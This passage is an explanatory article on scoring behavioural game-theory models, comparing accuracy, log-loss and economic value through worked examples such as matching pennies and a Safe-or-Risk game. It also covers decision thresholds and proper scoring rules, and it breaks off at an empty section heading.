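# Economic value as a measure of behavioural predictions, compared with accuracy and log-loss

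## Predicting another player's move, and three ways to score the prediction

Behavioural game theory studies how people actually play games of strategy, rather than how perfectly rational players would. Much of the work is building models that predict what people will do, and researchers can score these models in three ways. Accuracy is how often a model is right, log-loss is based on the probability it gave to what happened, and economic value is what someone would earn by acting on its predictions.

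Researchers disagree about which score to use. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists seven common scores, none of which is economic value, and notes that a single paper often uses several of them for different experiments.

### Games and best responses

A game, in this sense, consists of players, a list of actions for each, and a rule that fixes everyone's payoff once all have chosen. With two players and a few actions the rule fits in a table. Matching pennies is the usual small example. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret, then show their coins. If the coins match, the Matcher wins a penny from the other player. If they differ, the Mismatcher wins it. The Matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

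| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player can settle on one action (a pure strategy) or choose at random, with a fixed probability for each action (a mixed strategy). When chance is involved, an action's value is its expected payoff, meaning its average payoff over many repetitions. Suppose the Mismatcher shows heads with probability p. A Matcher who shows heads then wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so heads is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. By the same reasoning, tails is worth 1 − 2p. The Matcher's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff, is heads if p is above one half and tails if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, both actions are worth zero, so the Matcher can choose either.

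A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player best-responds to the others. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix, or choose among their actions at random. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the combinations that "counter" it, in which every player gets the highest expected payoff available against the other players' original strategies. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and a fixed-point theorem shows that one must exist. In matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other side of the coin. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads or tails with equal probability.

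### The average and the next move

A forecast assigns a probability to each action another player may take. It has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy, but it describes how someone else expects the player to act, which may differ from the mixed strategy the player actually uses. Best-responding to a forecast means choosing the action that would have the highest average payoff if the forecast were true.

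Some models predict the average behaviour of a population, meaning the share of people who will choose each action in a game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people recruited online. Each person played 20 games drawn from a pool of 2,416, with no feedback between games. Every game had two players with two actions each. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same data scores 100%, Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with one step of reasoning about the opponent, some noise in people's choices and some aversion to risk scored 82%.

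In a single encounter with a stranger, there is little to forecast beyond the population's average, because the stranger has no record to study. Repeated play provides a record, and Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, use matching pennies to show why that matters. Suppose a population shows heads exactly half the time and a model forecasts exactly that. The forecast of the average is perfect, but it gives a player no reason to prefer heads or tails, because both have an expected payoff of zero. Now suppose players tend to show heads three times in a row, then tails three times in a row. The average is still one half, but someone who knows this habit and tracks where an opponent is in the cycle can forecast the next coin and win the penny most of the time.

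Real people are less regular than that, but engineers have been building machines that exploit their habits since the 1950s. At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger built a matching-pennies machine out of relays. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. The machine sorted each round into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won each of the last two rounds and whether it had repeated its choice between them. For each situation it kept a running count of whether repeating or switching would have won. The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53.3%, but it is more than six standard deviations above what a coin-flipper would be expected to win.

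Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner comparison in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. Thirty volunteers each played two runs of 150 rounds against a computer. In one run, the program estimated how many steps ahead the person was reasoning, revised the estimate after every round, and chose the side that would beat the move it forecast. In the other, it picked sides at random with equal odds, which is the equilibrium strategy. Nobody told the volunteers that the runs differed. The forecasting program beat 27 of the 30. The random program's total stayed close to zero, as expected, since that strategy breaks even on average against any opponent.

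Rock-paper-scissors allows a rough estimate of how much a prediction loses by using only average move frequencies. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students play 300 rounds each for money. On average, the students chose rock about 107 times, paper 96 times and scissors 97 times. Someone who knew only those totals would do best to play paper every round, beating rock 107 times and losing to scissors 97 times, for a net gain of about 10 rounds in 300. This assumes the students wouldn't notice the pattern, though in practice they would. The researchers' program instead predicted each move from the student's last few moves. It ran several forecasters with different memory lengths and followed whichever had done best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students, by an average margin of about 37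 rounds with five forecasters and 36 with ten.

Even averages that account for the previous round can hide patterns in individual play. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) analyses moves from an online experiment according to what happened in the round before, such as whether the player had just won. Averaged over the population, most of the resulting probabilities were still near one third. Yet a program that forecast each player's next move beat the 298 players in the analysis by an average of 15.4 net rounds in 300. Arai and colleagues favour the explanation that people switch between simple rules every few rounds and that each person has their own set of rules, so different players' habits cancel out in the average. The standard deviation of the players' results was 28.1 rounds, so a fair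 number of them probably beat the program.

### Accuracy and log-loss

A model of a player's next move uses the history of play to make a forecast each round. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), for example, a behavioural model takes in the player's latest action, the opponent's latest action and the resulting payoff, updates an internal memory, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. The study's human data consist of 129,087 choices by 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors.

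Write f<sub>t</sub>(a) for the probability that the model gave to action a in round t, a<sub>t</sub> for the action the player actually took, and T for the number of rounds. Accuracy, or the hit rate, is the share of rounds in which the action forecast as most likely was the one taken:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[a_t = \arg\max_a f_t(a)\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. This score depends only on which action the model considers most likely. If the two actions are heads and tails, a model that gives heads a 51% probability gets the same score as one that gives it 99%, whichever the player chooses.

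Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, takes the size of the probability into account. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the action taken, and lower is better:

$$\text{Log-loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln f_t(a_t)$$

The log-loss for a round is 0 if the model gave probability 1 to the action the player took. It is 0.69 if the model gave that action a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and 4.61 for one hundredth. If the model gave the action probability 0, the log-loss is infinite, and one such round makes the average infinite too. The equilibrium forecast for rock-paper-scissors gives each move a probability of one third, so its log-loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, in every round whatever the other player does. That makes it a convenient baseline for other models.

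The names of these measures vary between papers, which can confuse readers comparing figures. Negative log-likelihood is log-loss without the division by T. The "error rate" in d'Eon and colleagues is the average of one minus the probability given to the action taken, so a 70% forecast for an action that then occurs has an error of 0.3, even though it counts as a full hit. This error rate equals one minus the hit rate only when the model puts all its probability on one action.

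The formulas for accuracy and log-loss don't include payoffs. Economic value measures what a player earns by best-responding to the model's forecasts, relative to a stated baseline or ceiling.

### Safe or Risk

A very small game is enough to show all three measures at work. You choose Safe or Risk while another player chooses Left or Right, and neither of you sees the other's choice beforehand. Your payoffs are:

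| | Other player goes Left | Other player goes Right |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1 | 1 |
| **You choose Risk** | 5 | 0 |

The table omits the other player's payoffs. They might help someone forecast that player's move, but they aren't needed to choose a response once the forecast is made.

The other player goes Left 30% of the time and Right 70% of the time, independently from round to round, so the best forecast of both the average and the next move is Left 30%, Right 70%. Over a long run, a model that gives this forecast every round has an accuracy of 70%, because it ranks Right as more likely and Right comes up in 70% of rounds. Its log-loss is 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 0.357, or about 0.61.

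Safe always pays 1. Risk pays 5 if the other player chooses Left and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5q, where q is the probability of Left. The two expected payoffs are equal when q = 0.2. This is the game's decision threshold, the probability of the other player's action at which the best response changes. Risk is the best response above this threshold, and Safe below it.

The true probability that the other player goes Left is 30%, so Risk is the best response, with an expected payoff of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 against 1 for Safe. Over a hundred rounds, Risk earns about 150 and Safe earns exactly 100. Risk may still feel like the wrong choice during play, because the other player goes Right in about seventy of those rounds, and Risk then earns nothing while Safe would have earned 1.

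## What economic value measures, and against which baseline

Over a hundred rounds of Safe or Risk, advice to play Risk earns about 50 more than advice to play Safe. The value of the forecast itself depends on what the player would have done without it. A player who would have chosen Risk anyway gains nothing from hearing that the other player goes Left 30% of the time, while a player who would have chosen Safe in every round gains the full 50. Economic value therefore has to be measured against a baseline, and researchers have used more than one.

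### A theory as paid advice

The idea grew out of a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He writes that a normative theory, one that tells people how to play, must produce strategies "at least as good as what people can do without them". He was discussing games in which players need to coordinate. In one example, two players who can't communicate each draw a line dividing a map of the United States, and they earn something only if the lines are identical. There are infinitely many possible lines, but Schelling's experiments suggested that people cope with such problems by looking for something on the map that both will notice. A theory that used only the mathematics of the game and ignored the landmarks would give worse advice than people need. Schelling proposed this standard as a minimum for theories of correct play, not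 as a way to score forecasts.

Some forty years later, two behavioural economists, Camerer and Ho, turned that minimum into a measurement. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong credit Schelling with the inspiration and trace the measure to Camerer and Ho's *Strategic Learning and Teaching* (2000). They treat a theory like a consultant's advice. Its value is the difference between what the client's decisions earn with the advice and what they earn without it. *Economic Value of EWA Lite* (2001), a paper about a theory of how people learn in games, applies this to experiments by asking how much more the subjects would have earned if they had followed the theory's recommendations.

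Economic value is a private measure, counting only the benefit to the client who receives the advice. Camerer and colleagues note that a policymaker would care about allocative efficiency, roughly the total benefit to everyone involved. In matching pennies, a client would pay for advice that wins more pennies, but the total would not change because every penny gained comes from the other player.

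### From forecast to payoff

The calculation takes a record of how people actually played and works out what someone would have earned by following the model:

1. Fit the model to other data, so that it has no inside knowledge of the play it will advise on.
2. Feed the model whatever the player had seen up to that round, and have it forecast the other player's next action.
3. Work out each available action's expected payoff under the forecast, and pick the highest.
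4. Look up what that action would have earned against the action the other player really took.
5. Average over all rounds, and compare the result with the baseline.

Keep the notation used for accuracy and log-loss, and write u(r, a) for the payoff from choosing r when the other player chooses a. The recommended action r<sub>t</sub> and the model's average payoff M are then

$$r_t = \arg\max_r \sum_a f_t(a)\,u(r,a), \qquad M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(r_t, a_t)$$

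The forecast affects the result only through the choice of r<sub>t</sub>. A model that is confidently wrong may predict a large payoff in step 3, but step 4 counts only what its recommendation would actually have earned. The calculation also keeps everyone's later moves unchanged, although following advice in one round can change how others play in the next. Ho, Camerer and Chong adjust for that effect in *The Economics of Learning Models*.

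Step 1 is meant to make the comparison fair. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out that a model fitted to the same game it advises on has data that a typical subject lacks, which biases its value upwards. They therefore fit the model to four sets of experiments and use it to give advice on the fifth. The model still draws on behaviour that the subjects never saw, but they think this is reasonable because distilled data is part of what people pay for when they buy a forecast. Subjects also have a sense of how people like themselves might react, which the model lacks.

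Their paper includes the data for a game that shows the whole calculation on real choices. Each person played without feedback, so there are no rounds to average over, and the actual distribution of the others' choices takes their place. The row player had four actions and the column player had two, Left and Right. These are the column player's payoffs, with the share of row players who chose each action:

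| Row player's action | Share of row players | Column player's payoff from Left | Column player's payoff from Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 92% | 66 | 31 |
| Upper middle | 0% | 14 | 55 |
| Lower middle | 0% | 42 | 37 |
| Bottom | 8% | 60 | 88 |

Top gives the row player more points than any other action, whatever the column player does, so equilibrium theory predicts Top with certainty. The best response to Top is Left, which earns 0.92 × 66 + 0.08 × 60, or about 65.5 points, against the real row players. The column players chose Left 64% of the time and Right the rest of the time. Right earned only 35.6 points, so they averaged 54.7. Equilibrium theory was therefore worth 10.8 points to a column player, relative to what the subjects earned.

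A cruder model forecasts that row players choose among their four actions at random. Under that forecast, Right has the higher expected payoff, at 52.75 against 45.5 for Left. Someone who followed the model's advice and played Right would have earned 35.6, 19.2 points less than the subjects earned without it.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference in this game. Camerer and colleagues first describe economic value in the 2004 paper as how much more players earn by best-responding to a theory's forecast than by "responding naively". If responding naively means treating the other player as random, equilibrium theory is worth about 30 points. Their formula instead uses the subjects' actual earnings as the baseline, which lowers the value to 10.8 points.

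Actual earnings are an awkward baseline because they reflect more than the subjects' ability to forecast. A column player who chose Right may have expected random play. They may also have foreseen Top but made a mistake in working out the best reply, or they may have been generous, since against Top the row player gets 82 from Right and only 45 from Left. Advice replaces both the subject's forecast and their choice, so the gain doesn't show how much is due to each.

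### Three ways to report the result

Besides the model's payoff M, three other averages matter. Write S for what the subjects actually earned. The clairvoyant payoff, C, is what a player would earn by best-responding to the true distribution of the others' actions, p(a). The hindsight optimum, H, is what a player would earn by knowing each actual move before choosing:

$$C = \max_r \sum_a p(a)\,u(r,a), \qquad H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_r u(r,a_t)$$

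Researchers have combined these into three versions of economic value:

$$\text{Gain} = M - S, \qquad \text{Share of available gain} = \frac{M-S}{C-S}, \qquad \text{Percentage of optimum} = 100\cdot\frac{M}{H}$$

The 2004 paper reports the first two. The third comes from Kolumbus and Noti, who add up all players' payoffs over all rounds of a game, divide by the total possible with perfect hindsight, and average the result over games. This calculation doesn't include the subjects' own earnings.

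In Safe or Risk the two ceilings are far apart. The clairvoyant player always chooses Risk and earns 1.5 per round on average. The player with hindsight chooses Risk only when the other player goes Left, and Safe otherwise, which earns 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. If the other player's moves are independent from round to round, no forecaster can earn the extra 0.7, because nothing in the past indicates which rounds will be the Left ones. The best possible forecast therefore scores 1.5 / 2.2, or 68% of the hindsight optimum. In a game with less at stake on each unpredictable move, the best possible forecast might score 95%, so percentages of the optimum can't be compared across games.

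The clairvoyant payoff is the more sensible ceiling, but computing it requires knowing the true distribution of choices. This is manageable when many people play a game once each. Camerer and colleagues use the actual distribution of choices made by all the other subjects, and since a theory recommends one course of action per game, no theory can do better than the best response to that distribution. Repeated play is harder because the right distribution is the one for each round given everything that came before, which nobody observes. Against the player who alternates three heads with three tails, a clairvoyant payoff computed from the overall distribution is zero, and a model that tracks the cycle would easily beat it. The hindsight optimum is more practical because anyone can compute it from the record of moves and payoffs.

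The same result can sound modest or impressive depending on the version. Camerer and colleagues give an example in the *Behavioural Game Theory* chapter, from a game in which groups of seven people each choose a number from 1 to 14 and earn an amount that depends on their own number and the group's median. Subjects earned 837 pennies each. Following either of two related learning models would have earned them 879 to 882, and knowing every median in advance would have earned 892. The gain is about 5% of what the subjects earned. It is also about 80% of the gain that was available. As a percentage of the optimum, the models score about 99%, which sounds superb until one notices that the subjects scored 94% by themselves. (The chapter calls 892 the clairvoyant payoff. Since it rests on knowing the actual medians and not just their distribution, it is a hindsight optimum in the sense used here.)

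### Adding a constant to every payoff

Suppose an experimenter running Safe or Risk adds 10 to every payoff, perhaps by including a participation fee, so that Safe pays 11 and Risk pays 15 or 10. The decision doesn't change, because the threshold is still 20% and Risk still earns 0.5 more than Safe on average. But as a percentage of the optimum, Safe's earnings rise from 45% (1 out of 2.2) to 90% (11 out of 12.2), and Risk's rise from 68% to 94%. The gap between good and bad advice therefore shrinks from 23 percentage points to four.

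The other two versions need a figure for what the players earn unaided. Say they choose Risk in 40% of rounds, regardless of what the other player is about to do, so that they average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The table compares them with three sources of advice, including a model whose forecasts wobble around the decision threshold and lead it to recommend Risk in 80% of rounds:

| Who chooses | Average payoff | Gain | Share of available gain | Percentage of optimum | Percentage of optimum after adding 10 |
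|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always recommends Safe | 1.0 | −0.2 | −67% | 45% | 90% |
| Players unaided | 1.2 | 0 | 0% | 55% | 92% |
| Model that recommends Risk in 80% of rounds | 1.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 64% | 93% |
| Model that always recommends Risk | 1.5 | 0.3 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

The gain and the share of the available gain need only one column each, because adding 10 leaves both unchanged. The constant raises M, S and C equally and cancels when one is subtracted from another. M / H involves no subtraction, so the constant is added to both the numerator and the denominator, and a larger constant moves every score closer to 100%. A change of currency that doubles every payoff also doubles the gain but leaves both ratios the same, so only the share of the available gain is unaffected by both changes.

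Even without participation fees, the zero point of a payoff table is often a bookkeeping choice. In matching pennies, one can record the winner's result as +1 and the loser's as −1. Kolumbus and Noti instead have the winner receive both pennies, which makes the payoffs 2 and 0. A forecaster who wins 60% of rounds averages 0.2 out of a possible 1 under the first method, which is 20% of the optimum, and 1.2 out of a possible 2 under the second, which is 60%.

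Within a single game, the percentage still ranks models correctly if the optimum is positive, because every model's payoff is divided by the same number. It becomes misleading when someone treats the size of a gap as meaningful or averages percentages over games with different minimum payoffs. A model's lead in a game with a high minimum payoff then counts for less than an equally valuable lead in a game with a lower one. Showing what an uninformed forecast would earn helps readers interpret the size of a gap, and Kolumbus and Noti plot the score of a forecast that gives each action the same probability.

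### When players are already in equilibrium

Subjects in a Nash equilibrium are already earning the clairvoyant payoff, so S = C, and no forecast can improve on it. Equilibrium theory therefore has an economic value of zero, even though it predicts these players perfectly. The 2004 paper states that models which assume disequilibrium will have negative value in this case. The later chapter's "zero or negative" is more exact, because against a matching-pennies opponent who shows heads half the time, even a wildly wrong forecast doesn't lower a player's payoff. In the game with four rows, by contrast, suppose every row player had chosen Top and every column player had chosen Left. Following the forecast of random play would then have lowered a column player's payoff by 35 points, from 66 to 31.

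Value can also be negative when players are out of equilibrium. A theory subtracts value whenever acting on it earns less than the subjects' own judgement, as happened with the forecast of random play on the real data. Camerer, Ho and Chong find in *Functional EWA* that equilibrium theories often subtract value, while most learning theories add it.

A little algebra shows what a gain consists of:

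$$M - S = (C - S) - (C - M)$$

The first bracket is what the players lose by failing to best-respond to one another. The second is what someone following the model's advice loses because of errors in its forecast. Only the second depends on the model. If the column players in the four-row game had all chosen Left, and the row players had behaved as they did, equilibrium theory would have made the same forecast and the same recommendation, and the recommendation would have earned the same 65.5 points. But its value would have dropped from 10.8 to zero, because the column players would already have been doing what it recommended.

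When two models give advice on the same data, the first bracket is the same for both, so the difference between their gains depends only on the models. Across experiments, the difference also depends on the subjects' skill. The share of the available gain partly adjusts for this by dividing by C − S, but it becomes erratic as the subjects get close to the ceiling. If the players of Safe or Risk earned 1.49 unaided, a model that recommended Safe would score −4,900%. At the ceiling, the denominator is zero and the share is undefined.

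Camerer and colleagues propose using the economic value of equilibrium theory to measure how far a group is from equilibrium, because the theory is worth nothing to players already there. This works in the four-row game but isn't reliable in general, since equilibrium theory may give bad advice to people who are far from equilibrium. In their set of 22 games with mixed equilibria, clairvoyant advice would have more than doubled subjects' earnings, but following equilibrium theory would have reduced those earnings by about 5%, which taken alone might suggest that subjects had little to learn. The clairvoyant gain, C − S, is the better measure, though it captures departures from equilibrium in money rather than in behaviour. For example, an opponent in matching pennies who shows heads 52% of the time is out of equilibrium, but exploiting the habit earns only 0.04 pennies a round.

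### Can a correct model be worth anything?

A theory that accurately describes how people play can still have positive economic value, because the client uses it to forecast what people will do and then best-responds, rather than imitating them. The people themselves may not be best-responding, so the client can earn more than they do. Camerer and colleagues make this point in the chapter, in reply to the objection that following an accurate theory should earn only what people already earn and that a positive value must therefore be a sign of error.

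In the beauty contest game, for example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Suppose the last average was 30 and each player reasons that two thirds of 30 is 20. A model that describes them correctly forecasts an average of 20, so a client who uses that forecast picks a number near 13 and wins. The other players are learning, but they haven't allowed for everyone else learning too. Camerer and colleagues compare the client to a soldier who aims ahead of a moving target.

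Camerer and colleagues' 2004 cognitive hierarchy model assumes this kind of limited foresight. Some players choose at random, others best-respond to random players, and each further type best-responds to a mixture of the types below it. If the model is right, its recommendation is what the players who think the most steps ahead would choose. Its economic value is then the extra payoff from thinking many steps ahead instead of the average number. They suggest that where this payoff is small, it may explain why more people don't think harder.

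A correct model of sophisticated players should have no economic value, because they already anticipate one another and would learn nothing from it. A value of zero can therefore come from an excellent model of skilled players or a mediocre model of unskilled ones. To tell which, we can compare the players' earnings with the clairvoyant payoff. Skilled players already earn close to that payoff, while unskilled players could have earned more, but the model's predictions didn't help them do so.

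## Why a more accurate forecast can be worth less

A forecast earns money only by changing what a player does, so forecasts that lead to the same choice are worth the same, however much they differ. If the decision threshold lies between two forecasts, they can be worth very different amounts even when they are nearly identical. Accuracy and log-loss don't depend on where that threshold is, so the forecast that scores better on them can earn less.

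### Finding the threshold

Safe or Risk has a threshold of 20%, and the same calculation works for any game with two actions on each side. Take a player choosing between actions X and Y against someone who goes Left with probability q and Right otherwise. Write g for how much more X pays than Y if the other player goes Left, and c for how much less X pays if the other player goes Right. The expected advantage of X over Y is then

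$$qg - (1-q)c = (g+c)(q-\theta), \qquad \text{where } \theta = \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If g and c are both positive, X is the best response when q is above θ, and Y is when q is below it. If both are negative, the same rule holds with X and Y swapped. Risk pays 4 more than Safe against Left and 1 less against Right, so θ is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. In matching pennies, g and c are both 2, so θ is one half.

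Weather forecasters call a version of this number the cost/loss ratio. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) gives the example of a fruit grower who can spray trees with water to protect them from a freeze. If spraying costs $200 and would prevent a $1,000 loss, the grower should spray whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, even when a freeze is less likely than not. A grower with a more valuable crop would have a lower threshold. Accuracy always has a threshold of 50% when there are two possible outcomes. Log-loss has no threshold and responds to every change in the probability.

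The formula also shows that a player whose forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold makes the wrong choice and loses (g + c) × |q − θ| per round on average, where q is the true probability. This loss doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from q.

### Two forecasts of the same player

In Safe or Risk, the other player goes Left 30% of the time. Suppose forecast F puts the probability of Left at 18% in every round, and forecast H puts it at 60%. (H is only a label here, not the hindsight optimum.)

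| Forecast | Probability of Left | Accuracy | Log-loss | Best response | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 18% | 70% | 0.653 | Safe | 1.0 |
| Truth | 30% | 70% | 0.611 | Risk | 1.5 |
| H | 60% | 30% | 0.795 | Risk | 1.5 |

Forecast F is off by 12 percentage points and forecast H by 30. F also correctly ranks Right as the more likely move and has the better log-loss. But its forecast of 18% is just below the 20% threshold, so a player who trusts F chooses Safe and gives up (4 + 1) × (0.3 − 0.2), or 0.5 a round. H greatly overstates the probability but is on the correct side of the threshold, so a player who trusts it chooses Risk and earns as much as someone who knows the true probability.

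Any forecast of Left between about 9% and 20% beats H on both accuracy and log-loss and still earns less, so the example doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers. The payoffs are long-run averages, though, and the difference can easily be missed in a short record of play. Always choosing Risk has a 15% chance of earning less than always choosing Safe over ten rounds, and about a 1% chance over a hundred.

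The same thing happens in medicine, where missing a disease is often much worse than treating someone who doesn't have it. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two hypothetical tests for a condition that 20% of patients have. The first finds half of the cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, so among 1,000 patients it misses 100 cases, raises 40 false alarms and is right 86% of the time. The second finds 95% of the cases but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients, so it misses 10 cases, raises 400 false alarms and is right 59% of the time.

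Now suppose a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the treatment threshold is 5%. The second test finds 90 more cases, and its 360 extra false alarms do about as much harm as 19 missed cases, so it is clearly the better test. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports a similar problem with the F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning that combines the share of cases a test finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the paper's cancer-detection scenario, F1 was highest for a test with fewer false alarms, even though a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm leads to a biopsy.

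Stakes can also vary between rounds. In ten rounds of matching pennies, nine might be played for a penny and one for a dollar. A model that predicts only the dollar round correctly has an accuracy of 10%, but its user finishes 91 cents ahead.

### The true forecast always does best

On average, no forecast gets a higher accuracy, a lower log-loss or a larger payoff than the true forecast. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, or a strictly proper one if every other forecast does worse.

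For economic value, the proof takes a few lines. Write r(f) for the action that a player chooses in response to forecast f, and U(r, p) for the expected payoff of action r when the true distribution of the other player's actions is p:

$$U(r,p) = \sum_a p(a)\,u(r,a)$$

A player who trusts forecast f earns U(r(f), p) on average. A player who knows p chooses r(p), which by definition has the highest expected payoff under p. Therefore

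$$U(r(f),p) \le U(r(p),p) \quad \text{for every forecast } f$$

The right-hand side is the clairvoyant payoff. The gain also subtracts what the subjects earned, but this makes no difference because their earnings don't depend on f. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the same argument for almost any decision problem, with or without another player.

Economic value isn't strictly proper, because the forecast f affects the payoff only through the choice of action. In Safe or Risk, every forecast of Left above 20% earns the same payoff as forecasting the true probability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, make this point about yes-or-no events in general, noting that a score built on a single threshold can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it. More actions create more thresholds,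 but with finitely many actions and infinitely many possible forecasts, many forecasts must still lead to the same action. Log-loss is strictly proper, so any departure from the truth makes it worse on average.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making*, by Hu and Wu (2024), and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) both state the converse, that every proper scoring rule is the best-response payoff in some decision problem. In that problem, the player's action is to announce a probability distribution, and the payoff is the score. If the score is proper, announcing what one believes is a best response. Log-loss is therefore also the payoff in a decision problem, one faced by a bettor.

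A proper scoring rule guarantees only that a perfect model scores best or ties for best. This is of limited use for comparing models of human behaviour because, as d'Eon and colleagues point out, a model with few parameters often can't produce the true distribution, so the researcher has to choose among wrong forecasts.

In one medical example, a model with a worse Brier score has a higher net benefit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and like log-loss it is strictly proper. Net benefit counts the cases a model finds, minus a penalty for false alarms that depends on the threshold. Assel and colleagues start with a well-calibrated risk model, whose probabilities match how often the disease occurs, and make two distorted versions by shifting all the probabilities up or down. The well-calibrated model does best on both measures. Of the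 two distorted models, the one that overestimates risk has the worse Brier score (0.1708 against 0.1540, where lower is better) but the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.1583 against 0.1483).

Treating everyone, the baseline that uses no model, has a net benefit of 0.1579. The model that overestimates risk is barely better than this baseline, and the model that underestimates risk is worse.

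A good log-loss does limit how much a player can lose. If a forecast f of Left is on the wrong side of the threshold, the threshold lies between f and the true probability q, so |q − θ| can't be larger than |q − f|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that |q − f| is at most the square root of half the excess log-loss, which is the expected log-loss of the forecast minus that of the truth. It follows that

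$$\text{payoff lost per round} \le (g+c)\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess log-loss}}{2}}$$

Forecast F has an excess log-loss of 0.042, so acting on it can reduce a player's payoff by at most 0.73 a round, and it reduces it by 0.5. Forecast H has an excess of 0.184 and a maximum reduction of 1.52, but acting on it doesn't reduce the payoff at all. A model with a nearly perfect log-loss is therefore safe to act on, at least if the stakes aren't enormous. But when two models are both some way from the truth, a player can't tell from their log-losses which one to follow.

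### Accuracy as pay for guessing

Accuracy is also a best-response payoff. Suppose a player's only task is to guess the other player's next move, earning one point if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The best response to a forecast is to name the move with the highest forecast probability, and the average payoff is the share of correct guesses. Someone who knew every move in advance would earn one point per round, so the player's percentage of this hindsight optimum equals their accuracy.

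With two possible moves, the guesser's threshold is one half because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, object to accuracy for this reason, calling perfectly symmetric costs a strong assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a guessing contest, but in Safe or Risk, choosing Safe when the other player goes Left loses four times as much as choosing Risk when they go Right.

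The proof for economic value therefore also covers accuracy, which is proper but not strictly proper under the usual definition. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) defends this view against claims on statistics blogs that accuracy is improper. Schneider and colleagues write in a footnote that accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule, which would be correct if they had written "strictly proper".

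The average probability that a model gave to the action taken resembles accuracy, but it is an improper measure. The error rate in d'Eon and colleagues' paper is one minus this average. In their example, 6 of 10 people defect and 4 cooperate. Forecasting a 60% chance of defection gives an error rate of 0.48, but forecasting 100% lowers it to 0.40. In Safe or Risk, the true forecast averages 0.58 on this measure, while a forecast that Left never happens averages 0.70. Kolumbus and Noti describe their accuracy measure as the hit rate, but their printed formula gives this average unless each forecast is first rounded to 0 or 1.

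Rounding is the standard repair. Brehmer and Gneiting show that an improper score can usually be made proper by replacing each forecast, before scoring it, with the report that would score best if the forecast were true. For the average probability with two possible actions, this means raising the likelier action's probability to 100%, which turns the score into the hit rate. Economic value works the same way, since it scores the best response to a forecast rather than the forecast itself.

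Ties need some care as well. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, sets out three conventions for a forecast that ranks two or more outcomes equally:

- **Every tied outcome counts as a correct guess.** With two outcomes, a 50–50 forecast is then right every time. In Safe or Risk it would have an accuracy of 100%, against 70% for the truth.
- **Every tie counts as a miss.** A 50–50 forecast then scores zero even when it is true, and nudging it to 51% would raise the score to about half.
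- **A fixed order picks one of the tied outcomes.** This matches a guess that somebody could actually make, and it keeps accuracy proper.

Half credit for a two-way tie also works, because a coin flip would earn the same on average. Ahmadian notes that the software released with an earlier paper on the subject uses the permissive convention, even though that convention may look like an obvious mistake.

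Ahmadian mainly worries that strictly proper scores can favour a forecast whose top guess is wrong. In one example with three possible outcomes, a forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% narrowly backs the wrong outcome but gets a Brier score of 0.520, better than the 0.653 of another forecast that backs the right one. The remedy is to add a penalty for every wrong top guess. That makes sense for someone whose job is to name the outcome, but a player in a game has less reason to want it, because an opponent's most likely move doesn't always determine the best response.

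### Matching pennies, dominant actions and ties

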